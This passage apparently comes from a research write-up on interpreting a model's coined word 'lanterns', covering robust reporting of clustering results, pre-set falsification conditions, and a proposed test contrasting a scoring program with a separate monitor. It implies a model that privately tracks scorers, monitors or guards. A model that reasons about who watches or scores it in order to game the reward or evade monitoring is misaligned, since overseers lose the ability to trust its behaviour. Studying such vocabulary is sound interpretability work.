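That study covered one small model and one task, and finding such parts is different from grouping a word's uses. The study is still a good reason to report how the "lanterns" groups change with the layer, the scaling and the algorithm. The analyst tried 24 combinations, and 20 gave nearly the same two groups. In the other four, the algorithm split the larger group by task. Reporting only the best-looking combination would hide this. Mahale also reports that more than half of the 15,840 combinations that ran produced no answer, and the analyst should likewise report any passages they dropped.

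A verdict about a word needs conditions that would overturn it, and the analyst should choose them before running the next test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests of AI models, asks for the same for any trend or forecast in a report. Kou and colleagues chose such conditions in advance for six predictions about "wait". Their paper reports that three failed, one found no support and two were not tested.

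For "lanterns", the analyst could add a sixth task in which one program scores the run and a separate monitor only records it. If "lanterns" means "whatever scores the run", the model should rarely use it for the monitor. The report could state in advance that 15 or more such uses out of 50 would lead the analyst to replace the gloss with a broader one, such as "whatever observes the run". The analyst would have to drop the second sense, guards, if the word turned out to refer to the game's scoring program in most of a new set of passages that labellers had first read as being about guards.
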